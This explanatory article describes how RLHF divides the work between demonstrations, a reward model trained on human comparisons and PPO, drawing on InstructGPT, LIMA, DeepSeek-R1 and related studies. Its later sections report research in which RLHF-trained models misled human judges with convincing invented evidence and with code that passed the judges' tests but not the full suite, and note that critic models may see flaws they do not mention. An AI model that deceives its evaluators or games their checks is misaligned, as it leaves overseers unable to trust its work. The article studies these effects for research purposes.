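# How RLHF divides the work between human judges, a reward model and PPO

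## Background: training a language model on human judgments

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers apply it to a model that already produces fluent text, to make its answers more useful. People write a fairly small number of example answers and judge a larger number of machine-written ones, saying which of several is better. A second model, the reward model, learns from those judgments to score answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm, classically proximal policy optimization (PPO), then trains the language model to write answers that score well. OpenAI used RLHF in 2022 to build InstructGPT. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the method became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released later that year.

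### What a pretrained model does

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, often whole words and sometimes pieces of words. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) give the example of "learning", which can be one token or split into "learn" and "-ing". Given any text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text, until it draws a special token that marks the end.

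The probability of a whole passage follows by multiplication. Write x for the text a user supplies and y for the text the model adds, with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on up to yₘ. Then

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

where π stands for the model's probabilities and the bar means "after". Suppose an addition has two tokens, the first with probability 0.5 and the second, once the first is in place, with probability 0.2. The addition as a whole then has probability 0.1. The formula is worth keeping in mind, because all later training of the model amounts to making some additions more probable at the expense of others.

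The model gets its probabilities from pretraining. It starts with random parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and a training algorithm runs it over an enormous body of text. At each position, the algorithm compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters to make that token more probable. For Llama 3, a model from Meta, Zeng and colleagues put the amount of text at more than 15 trillion tokens and the vocabulary at 128,000. Nobody has to label the text, since the right answer at every position is the token that comes next. The model also learns grammar, many facts and most written styles, all of which help with prediction.

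Pretraining produces a "base model", which continues the text it is given, and the continuation is often not an answer. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the announcement of InstructGPT, gives an example in which someone asked the base model GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 responded with similar requests, to explain gravity, relativity and the big bang to a six-year-old, which is reasonable as a prediction of how the text continues. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, explains similar behavior by noting that one quiz question usually follows another in the training text.

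A base model can still contain the knowledge needed to answer a question. Lambert prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", and it correctly continued with George W. Bush. It then generated text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties, ending with a note about the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which was made by further training Llama 3.1, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

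A user can get around some of this with the prompt, for instance by putting a few finished question-and-answer pairs before the real question so that an answer becomes the likely continuation, and this helps a good deal. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, argues that prompting does not fully solve the problem because predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

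Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that training on human-written text does not distinguish important errors from trivial ones. The training algorithm corrects a model that expected "large" where the writer put "big" in the same way as it corrects one that expected the wrong year, though a reader would object only to the second error. The model also learns to give some probability to everything people have written, including bad writing. A model could therefore get better at its training task and still have no particular tendency to write what a careful person would write.

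### One request in the terms of reinforcement learning

Stiennon and colleagues trained language models to write short summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, a nervous twenty-year-old man asks for tips for his first ever date, which is the next day. He and a girl he met at a festival are going to cycle for half an hour to the beach, but the weather is too poor for swimming. The text that goes into the model, here the post and the request to summarize it, is the *prompt*. The text that comes out, here the summary, is the *response*.

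One of their models had learned only to imitate summaries that people had written. Its response mentioned a beach date with a girl he had met a few days before, and asked what to bring and what to do. Another model had gone on to train on human judgments, and its response kept the fact that this was his first date ever, along with the cycling and the nerves. Both summaries are readable and neither makes anything up. Most readers would probably choose the second, since the first date is the reason he is asking, and they could choose within seconds without being able to state the rule they had applied. (The researchers picked this post because it was short, so it illustrates the task and settles nothing about which model is better in general.)

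In reinforcement learning, the language model is called the *policy*, a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) observe in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that a language model can serve as a policy without modification if one fixes the beginning of the text as the prompt and lets the model generate the rest. The *reward* is a number that expresses how good a response to a given prompt is. Training repeats three steps: the policy generates a response, the response receives a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-reward responses more probable and low-reward responses less probable. An *episode* is one pass from prompt through response to reward.

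Training aims to raise the average reward of the policy's responses. Suppose the policy could write only three summaries of the beach post, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 1, 2 and 4. The average reward would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.9. If training moved the probabilities to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the average would rise to 2.5. In general, the goal is to maximize the expected value of r(x, y), the reward for response y to prompt x, when prompts come from some collection and responses come from the policy. A real policy has far too many possible responses to list, so the algorithm has to work from samples.

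Nobody in this loop shows the policy what a better summary looks like, whereas in imitation the training text fixes the right token at every position. As Verma puts it, imitation makes someone else's tokens more likely, while reinforcement learning raises the expected reward of the model's own. The policy can therefore learn to write better summaries than the people it first imitated, provided that better summaries receive higher rewards. But if the policy never produces anything worth rewarding, the algorithm has nothing to reinforce.

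Reinforcement learning is usually simpler for language models than for games. In a game, each move changes what the player faces next, and points may arrive at any time. Lambert explains that in the usual setup for language models, the episode ends with the response, and the next prompt comes from a fixed dataset regardless of what the model wrote. The reward usually covers the whole response, so a forty-token summary gets one number that doesn't show which tokens contributed to it.

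### The missing score

Reinforcement learning needs a source of rewards. In a game, the rules provide them, but no such rules exist for a summary or for most of what people ask of a language model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) described this difficulty before anyone had applied its method to large language models. The paper used the examples of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. An engineer could write a simple formula that roughly captures a clean table in terms of the robot's sensors, but a robot trained on that formula will often score well without doing what its owner wants.

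Summaries already had a rough formula of this sort. ROUGE is an automatic measure that counts how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one, so it can give a high score to a summary that is wrong. In the beach post, the young man says that asking the girl out was very hard for him. A summary in which she asks him out would share nearly all its words with a correct one but get the main event backwards. Stiennon and colleagues compared the two approaches and found that people judged the summaries better when training aimed at a reward model than when it aimed at ROUGE.

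People can do what the formula cannot, so the obvious remedy is to have them assign the rewards, but training requires too many. Christiano and colleagues called direct human scoring "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and estimated that the amount of feedback had to fall by several orders of magnitude. For language models, Ziegler and colleagues ran 2 million episodes to train each policy. At one minute per response, scoring them all would take a person about 33,000 hours, or more than sixteen years of full-time work, and training would have to pause for each batch of scores.

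"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" used 5,000 human judgments for tasks about writing style, or one for every 400 training episodes, and 60,000 for summarization, or about one for every 33. Because people judge only a sample of the responses, a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and its predictions serve as the reward for the responses that no person reads.

The full method has three stages:

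1. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), people write good responses to a set of prompts, known as *demonstrations*, and the pretrained model learns to reproduce them token by token.
2. In reward modeling, people make *comparisons*, saying which of two responses to the same prompt is better, and a separate network learns from these to give any response a number.
3. In reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model writes responses to a further set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO shifts the policy in small steps toward responses that score higher.

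The third stage needs prompts and computing power but no further human labels. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 unlabeled prompts for it. The human feedback for InstructGPT came from about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test and worked from written instructions. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the result reflects the stated preferences of those contractors and of the researchers who instructed them, not human values in general.

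### From simulated robots to general instructions

Experiments with learning from human ratings and rankings go back at least to 2011, mostly on small problems. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to deep neural networks, training simulated robots and Atari players on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. Two years later Ziegler and colleagues applied it to language, training a version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style and to summarize articles. The summarizer mostly copied sentences from the source because, as OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports, the labelers preferred them. In response, Stiennon and colleagues used larger models in 2020 and worked much more closely with their labelers, who preferred the models' summaries of Reddit posts to the ones the posters had written. Each of these models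 was trained for a narrow task. In 2022 OpenAI used the same method to train InstructGPT on the wide range of requests that customers typed into its test interface, and made the resulting models the default for outside developers.

In October 2026, Zeng and colleagues still presented supervised fine-tuning, a reward model and reinforcement learning as the standard RLHF pipeline. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, also ends with reinforcement learning against a learned reward model, but its developers used an existing reward model and collected no new human labels. At the leading companies, the pipeline is now one part of a longer process. Lambert describes this process as many rounds of training that also include reinforcement learning on tasks a program can check and, for several recent models, a late step that merges specialist models into one.

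## What each of the three stages contributes

InstructGPT is still the best case to take apart, because Ouyang and colleagues published where each input came from and had people judge the model after each stage. Their training prompts came from two groups, the contractors who did the labeling and the customers who used OpenAI's models:

| Stage | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from customers | What labelers did with them |
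|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | wrote a demonstration |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | ranked 4 to 9 responses |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | nothing |

The labelers had to write the first prompts as well as the first responses. Customers seldom typed plain instructions into GPT-3, presumably because it followed them badly. OpenAI therefore trained an early model on some of the labelers' demonstrations and offered it in the Playground, its test interface. The instructions customers typed there make up most of the two later datasets.

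The labelers wrote less than the figure of 11,295 suggests. They often wrote an instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers built several training prompts from each instruction by picking different sets of examples. Most demonstrations were also short, with half of those for labelers' prompts at 18 tokens or fewer and half of those for customers' prompts at 39 or fewer.

For the reward model, people only ranked responses that language models had written. Most came from SFT models, and a few from models already trained with PPO. In the third stage, the customers' prompts were the only human contribution.

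### The jobs of the SFT model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the demonstrations produces a model that usually attempts what the prompt asks for, and both later stages build on it. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes the standard arrangement, in which the SFT model generates the responses that people compare. Copies of it initialize the reward model and the policy. Another copy is frozen as the reference model, and the KL penalty lowers the reward as the policy moves away from that reference.

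Human comparisons are useful only if some of the responses are worth choosing. If OpenAI had asked its labelers to rank GPT-3's own continuations of the request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, they would have been choosing among lists of similar requests. A reward model trained on such rankings might learn to prefer tidy lists, but its training data would include no explanations, so its scores would be unreliable when PPO produced one.

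For a similar reason, the policy needs a decent starting point. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen good responses that the policy already produces. If a base model answers the question in one sample out of a thousand, most batches contain only failures. Imitation avoids this problem because it raises the probability of the right tokens even if the model would not have produced them. Verma advises practitioners to "win the SFT battle first", and to give partial credit if the reward still stays at zero.

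The SFT model serves as the reference for the KL penalty. The reward model's scores can be trusted to some extent on responses like the SFT model's, because people ranked responses of that kind. When Ouyang and colleagues removed the KL penalty, labelers rated the resulting model poorly.

The SFT stage is not needed to initialize the reward model. The main text of the InstructGPT paper describes starting the reward model from the SFT model. According to an appendix, the final reward model started, "mostly for historical reasons", from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on public language datasets, and starting from plain GPT-3 or the SFT model gave similar results.

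According to the appendix, "the SFT model" was also really two models. The one that labelers evaluated was trained for sixteen passes over the demonstrations. The one that PPO started from was trained for only two, with some pretraining text mixed in. The usual test of imitation is how well a model predicts demonstrations it has not seen. Performance on that test stopped improving after the first pass, but labelers preferred the responses of models that had trained for longer. OpenAI chose among its SFT models by their reward model scores, so the second stage also helped determine the result of the first.

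The order is hard to change, because PPO needs a score to maximize and the reward model needs responses to learn from. Without a reward model, developers can train only on demonstrations, unless they use a method that trains the policy directly on comparisons. Leaving out PPO does less damage. Lambert's *Lecture 2* describes a simpler substitute, in which the policy writes several responses to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the policy is trained on those as if they were demonstrations.

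### What labelers preferred, and what it cost

To see what each stage added, Ouyang and colleagues collected prompts from customers who had supplied none of the training data. Labelers compared each model's responses with those of the largest SFT model (175 billion parameters). GPT-3 did worst, though it improved when a well-chosen set of examples preceded each request. Two of the researchers had competed to find that set, spending an hour each, and the winner was chosen by reward model score. SFT did better than prompting, and PPO did better than SFT.

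In direct comparisons at the largest size, labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, to GPT-3 with the added examples 71% of the time (±4 points), and to the SFT model about 73% of the time (±2 points). Given those margins of error, the preference over GPT-3 with the added examples could still be slightly larger than the preference over the SFT model, as one would expect. Labelers even preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

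These judges might have favored a model only because it matched their own tastes, so the researchers hired a second group who had produced no training data. That group had much the same preferences. The researchers also worried that prompts submitted to early InstructGPT models would put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so they repeated the test on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 and got similar results.

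The gap between SFT and PPO is harder to interpret because the PPO model benefited from 33,000 ranked prompts that the SFT model never trained on. Most of those prompts came from real customers, while labelers had written most of the SFT prompts. The 73% therefore measures the combined effect of the second and third stages and their extra human data. We can't tell from it how the SFT model would have done if the labelers had spent the same hours writing more demonstrations.

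The kinds of tasks in the demonstrations made a large difference too. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0, which recast standard language tests as instructions. Labelers liked both models less than the one trained on about 13,000 demonstrations. The tests consist largely of classification and questions with short, checkable answers. Tasks like these made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

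SFT and PPO took far less compute than pretraining. Pretraining the largest GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to the work of a machine that performs a million billion operations a second for one day. SFT took 4.9, and PPO took 60 in the version OpenAI adopted, which mixes in pretraining text. Together they used less than 2% as much compute as pretraining. These figures leave out the reward model and the labelers' wages. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for its customers' requests, OpenAI would gain more from further training of this kind than from building larger models.

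### Repairing what PPO damaged

The first PPO models were worse than GPT-3 at some tasks. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax" and worried that people would keep using GPT-3 because of it. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models on four public tests, with a few solved examples in each prompt. Higher scores are better.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
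|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The repair was to continue pretraining during PPO. At each update, the program computes one adjustment that raises the reward and another that makes a batch of GPT-3's original training text more probable, and applies the two together. The quantity that training maximizes becomes

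reward − KL penalty + γ × (log-probability of pretraining text)

where γ, which OpenAI set at 27.8, fixes the weight of the added term. OpenAI used eight pretraining passages for every response the policy wrote, which roughly doubled the training time. As the last column shows, this recovered most of the loss, and on HellaSwag the model overtook GPT-3. Labelers' preferences barely changed. The paper applies the name InstructGPT to this version.

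The researchers also tried a stronger KL penalty, which is meant to keep the policy from drifting, on the smallest model with GPT-3 itself as the reference. Even at a hundred times the normal strength, the penalty did not restore the scores, and it held the reward down. This is probably because the penalty acts only on responses to customers' prompts. If customers rarely ask for a translation from French, the penalty does little to protect the ability to translate, while pretraining text exercises a far wider range of abilities. The researchers acknowledge that mixing pretraining text back in can also strengthen undesirable patterns in that text.

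### How few demonstrations will do

InstructGPT used only 13,000 demonstrations, and a year later Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried using 1,000. Their paper, *LIMA*, proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a few good examples of the format should be enough.

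"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta, on 1,000 examples, without training on comparisons or using reinforcement learning. Of the examples, 750 were answers from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, 200 were written for the paper, and 50 came from an existing collection of language tasks. People then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts. They rated its response at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65% of cases, and at least as good as GPT-4's in 43%. These figures include ties, and GPT-4 was the better model overall.

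In further tests on a smaller model, Zhou and colleagues found that more varied prompts and better answers helped, but using up to sixteen times as many examples from the same source did not. They also added 30 conversations to LIMA's original 1,000 single exchanges. The share of excellent replies in conversation rose from 45% to 76%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Thirty examples seem too few to teach a model to converse from nothing, so it must have largely had the ability already.

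That is good evidence about format but weaker evidence that the later stages of RLHF are unnecessary. LIMA and DaVinci003 started from different pretrained models, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the training method from that of the pretrained model. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that LIMA was less reliable than a finished product, and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt often led to a weak response.

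Later work narrowed the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and others on the same number of examples of a single task, either school mathematics or questions that require combining several facts. Each specialized copy did far better on its task than the LIMA copy. The choice of examples should have mattered much less if fine-tuning taught only how to address a user.

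Part of the dispute is about what "learned in pretraining" means. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) observes that some defenders of the hypothesis point to how little data adaptation needs, others to how few parameters have to change, and others to what prompting alone can do. The paper proposes a common measure, the length of the program needed to get good performance out of a model. Pretraining makes strong performance reachable, and further training greatly shortens the program needed to reach it. The same seems true of SFT in InstructGPT. GPT-3 could follow many instructions if someone spent an hour finding the right examples for the prompt, and the SFT model could follow them without examples.

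### Reinforcement learning without demonstrations

If pretraining supplies most of the ability, developers might drop the demonstrations. The Chinese company DeepSeek did so with R1-Zero, which it describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, using GRPO, a relative of PPO that grades each response against others to the same question. The researchers suspected that demonstrations would hold the model back, because people who write out a solution tend to leave out the steps where they checked their work or changed their minds.

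R1-Zero had no reward model either. Its questions came from mathematics, programming and logic, and a program checked whether the final answer was right and whether the response followed a set layout. Each question came after a fixed instruction to reason first and then answer. The share of problems it solved in one attempt on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

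Skipping SFT worked partly because the base model already solved about one problem in six, so there were successes to reinforce from the start. DeepSeek also reports that the model's pretraining pages included many answers written by OpenAI's models, which are similar to demonstrations. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested the same base model on 500 mathematics questions and found that it already wrote phrases such as "wait" and went back over its work. Reinforcement learning made the model do this more often, but the responses in which it did so were not necessarily more accurate.

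However, R1-Zero was a poor assistant. Its reasoning mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. To make the released model, R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and first fine-tuned it on several thousand demonstrations. After that step, the model scored 71.7 on a test of following instructions, against 46.6 for R1-Zero, but only 59.0 on AIME. DeepSeek then added a round of reinforcement learning, a second round of SFT and a final round of reinforcement learning, which raised the instruction-following score to 83.3 and the AIME score to 79.8. R1-Zero still scored higher than R1 on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, by 88.1 to 78.8.

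*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) found a similar drawback. Its researchers fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on a popular general-purpose dataset, saved copies at several points, and trained each with the same reinforcement learning. The more SFT a copy had received, the worse it performed afterward, and the base model, with no SFT, performed best.

Neither experiment relied on a learned reward to replace the demonstrations, so neither settles the matter for RLHF. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, came closer. They trained two small base models with GRPO against a reward model fitted to human preferences, with and without SFT beforehand. The table gives the average score on three chat tests, one of which allows negative scores:

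| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | −28.4 | −19.8 |
| SFT only | 7.1 | 12.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 9.8 | 23.5 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 32.1 | 31.0 |

Llama became a mediocre chat model with either stage alone and a much better one with both. Skipping SFT hurt Qwen far less. Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers had already tuned it for this kind of test, which would mean it needed less from SFT. The demonstrations came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model from Google, so some of the benefit of SFT may come from Gemini's skill rather than from the use of demonstrations.

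How much SFT a model needs therefore depends on what the base model can already do and how reliable the reward is. When the base model is strong and a program can check the answers, demonstrations can hinder training. For writing and conversation, a learned reward is easier to exploit than a program's check. For tasks without a reliable reward, DeepSeek had people help create the demonstrations and kept the reinforcement learning short.

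People now usually write only a small part of the SFT data. Lambert reports that soon after ChatGPT came out, around 10,000 good human-written examples could produce a leading model, but recent recipes use about a million prompts, and strong language models write most of the responses. Developers still pay people to write demonstrations for tasks that are new to the models, and Lambert gives professional work in healthcare and law as current examples.

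## Why people judge answers instead of writing them

Labelers for InstructGPT ranked responses to more than twice as many prompts as the demonstrations covered. Judging an answer usually costs less than writing one, but the main argument for relying on judgments is that people can often recognize a good answer they could not have written. A model trained on their judgments may therefore come to write better than they do. Judgments also address mistakes the model actually makes, whereas a demonstration only shows what someone else would have written.

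### Recognizing a good answer

Christiano and colleagues wanted to train systems on tasks where people can recognize the right behavior but not necessarily demonstrate it, such as a simulated robot doing a backflip. To demonstrate the backflip, a person would have to control every joint at every moment, and many robots have bodies quite unlike a human one. But almost anyone can say which of two short clips looks more like a backflip, and the robot learned to do one from about an hour of such feedback. In the paper's standard tasks, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description and then took three to five seconds per comparison.

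Any literate labeler can write some sort of text answer, but Lambert says it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, likewise describe evaluation as typically faster and easier than demonstration.

Jan Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), written at OpenAI, gives the fullest defense of the claim that judging work is easier than producing it. Leike's examples are that spectators can see who is winning a game they would play badly, and buyers can compare phones they could never build. He also gives figures for peer review at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. A paper takes perhaps a thousand hours to write and four reviews take about twelve hours in total, yet two committees reviewing the same papers agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept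 them.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the committees would have agreed on about 62% of the papers if each had accepted a quarter of them at random. Committees that overlooked the same flaws would also agree, so agreement alone does not show that they were right.

Leike acknowledges that some tasks are easier to do than to judge. It is easier to sign your name than to tell whether a signature is yours. Anyone with the right software can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very hard to tell whether a given file contains an encrypted picture of a dog.

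People who argue that checking an answer is generally easier than producing one often cite the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe. If it is true, there are problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly but has no quick way to find one. However, NP contains only problems whose solutions are quick to check, so the conjecture gives no reason to think that a new task will be easy to check. Outside NP, checking can be harder than solving. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it stops.

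In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth illustrates the objection with ordinary household goods, in which he sees flaws that buyers missed. If people are poor at checking what they buy, they may also be poor at checking work they delegate to an AI.

RLHF can work even when judging is hard, as long as judging is easier than writing, which answers part of this objection. Someone who overlooks a defect in a refrigerator probably wouldn't have built a better one. A judge can also reject work that is too obscure to check. If you ask for a program that stops and receive one whose behavior you can't predict, you can ask for a simpler one.

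This defense is weaker when something has shaped the answer to get past the judge. A person who writes an answer can stick to claims they know to be true, while a judge has to check whatever claims the model made. A historian can write down the date of a treaty in seconds but may need an hour to check a page about it, because they have to examine every sentence to be sure of finding a well-hidden error. Leike concedes that deliberately deceptive answers may be much harder to evaluate, and leaves open whether reviewing code is easier than writing it when the reviewer cannot run it.

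It also matters who does the judging, because a model can write better than people and still judge worse. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and people on the same tasks, first at writing an answer and then at picking the right one from a list. On 10 of 13 language datasets, at least one of the models did better than people at writing and worse at picking. GPT-4 always chose the right summary of a document when the other options were obviously off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People were accurate in both cases. *The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024) describes GPT-4 answering a question correctly and then marking the same answer as wrong.

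These models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The results still count against any universal rule that judging is easier than writing. They are fairly encouraging for RLHF with human judges, because the method has a model write and people choose, and each was better at its own part.

### Writing better than the demonstrators

If people can recognize better answers than they can write, the quality of their writing need not limit the model. Stiennon and colleagues tested this on Reddit posts that included short summaries by the posters. They used those summaries as demonstrations, and labelers compared each model's summaries with them. A model that imitated the posters perfectly should win about half the time.

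A supervised model, trained to imitate the posters' summaries, won 43% of these comparisons against them. A model a tenth of its size, with 1.3 billion parameters, won 61% after training on human feedback. A feedback model with 6.7 billion parameters did better still. Labelers rating summaries from 1 to 7 gave its summaries the top score 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the posters' and 20% for those of a supervised model of the same size.

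Judging can help a model surpass the people it imitates. Suppose one in five of the posters' summaries is excellent. A perfect imitator will also write an excellent summary one time in five. If a judge can tell which summaries are excellent, training can make such summaries more common, and the model will then write well more often than the posters do.

The feedback models wrote longer summaries, which can cover more of a post. Stiennon and colleagues estimate that length explains about a third of the feedback model's improvement over the supervised model at 6.7 billion parameters. When they controlled for length, the larger feedback model's win rate against the posters' summaries fell by about 5 points, to roughly 65%.

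A more serious limitation is that the human summaries came from posters summarizing their own posts for strangers on the internet. Professional editors would have been harder to beat. The judges were also the researchers' own labelers, whose preferences had shaped the training. But labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%), so their preferences were not unusual.

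The experiment shows that feedback can make a model write better than the writing it started from, but not better than the best human writing. How much the model can improve with feedback depends on which differences the judges can see. If no judge notices a particular difference between two summaries, the model learns nothing about that difference from further comparisons of them.

### What imitation copies

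Human-written text can be a poor training target. Stiennon and colleagues looked at a standard collection of news articles with human-written summaries, and their labelers preferred the first three sentences of an article to its summary. A model that imitated those summaries perfectly would therefore do worse, in the labelers' judgment, than a program that copies the first three sentences.

Supervised fine-tuning treats a harmless synonym like a false date because its loss at each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token the demonstrator wrote. If p is 0.5, the loss is about 0.69, whether the model gave the remaining probability to a synonym or to the wrong year. A person comparing two responses would ignore the synonym but should prefer the response with the correct year.

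The same loss rewards a model for copying poor demonstrations. If a tenth of the demonstrations contain invented details, the model lowers its loss by learning to invent details at about the same rate. Developers can filter the data or hire better writers, but the training algorithm cannot identify which demonstrations to ignore.

Another problem with imitation is that the model learns to predict tokens that follow text written by a person, but in use each token follows the model's own earlier tokens, including its mistakes. If the model begins a summary with the wrong person asking for the date, it has to continue from an opening that no demonstrator would have written. Comparisons can expose such failures because people judge whole responses written by the model or one like it.

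Comparisons also have faults. The preferred response is only better than the alternative, and Lambert points out that both may be wrong. Such a pair can still be useful for training, but it doesn't contain the right answer. People also tend to favor long responses, certain kinds of formatting, and text that flatters them or agrees with their views. They can also give too much weight to a response's opening. When West and colleagues asked crowd workers why they preferred GPT-4's answers to human ones, the workers often mentioned length and elegant style.

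A judge comparing two responses will treat a false date differently from a harmless synonym only if they notice that the date is false. Otherwise they may prefer the more fluent response, and the reward model will learn from that choice as readily as from a correct one.

### When judges cannot tell

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when answers are hard to check. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers trained models with PPO and had people judge responses from before and after the training. People judging the reading task had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Programmers judging the code had ten minutes per program and could run it on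 their own tests.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar question-and-answer arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models. For programming, they rewarded responses that passed the two easiest tests for the problem, to imitate the simple tests people tend to write. Judges approved more responses after each kind of training, but the share of correct responses hardly changed.

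| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong responses accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In the first row, the judges ended up doing worse than chance. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs, so the judges had not reduced their effort.

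After PPO, errors in the model's responses were harder to catch. Before PPO, the model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Afterward, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more convincing. Its programs also became harder to read, so judges relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, the program written after PPO passed every test the judge wrote but only 27% of the full test suite. The earlier program passed 58% of the suite but failed the judge's first test.

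Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute the explanation in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage. The policy received a version so short that it could not have determined the right answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. It therefore had little chance of earning reward by being correct, and the reward models could score only whether an argument sounded plausible. In the programming task, the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

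They then reran the reading task with the general reward model and a newer language model, and gave both the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the text again, the model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose. They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, since real judges often cannot check a long source either.

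The original human results still show that people under time pressure can become worse at judging a model after PPO. The criticism makes it much less likely that ordinary RLHF has an effect of that size when the model can find the correct answer. It also suggests that whatever scores an answer should have access to the evidence needed to check it. Similarly, when Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness, the models became more accurate, and people mistook their wrong answers for correct ones far less often.

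### Helping the judges

One response to hard tasks is to help people find mistakes. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to point out flaws in summaries. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the model's critique was that the setting was a video game. A labeler could confirm this from the story's last line, which names the king as "Minecraft Steve". With these critiques, labelers found about 50% more flaws. They were also 50% more likely to find the intended flaw in summaries that people had written to mislead them.

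The method works because checking a specific complaint is often easier than finding the flaw, even when the whole answer is hard to check. But it only helps if the critic mentions the flaw. Saunders and colleagues found signs that even their large models could detect problems they did not mention, and they saw no clear trend toward this gap closing as models grew.

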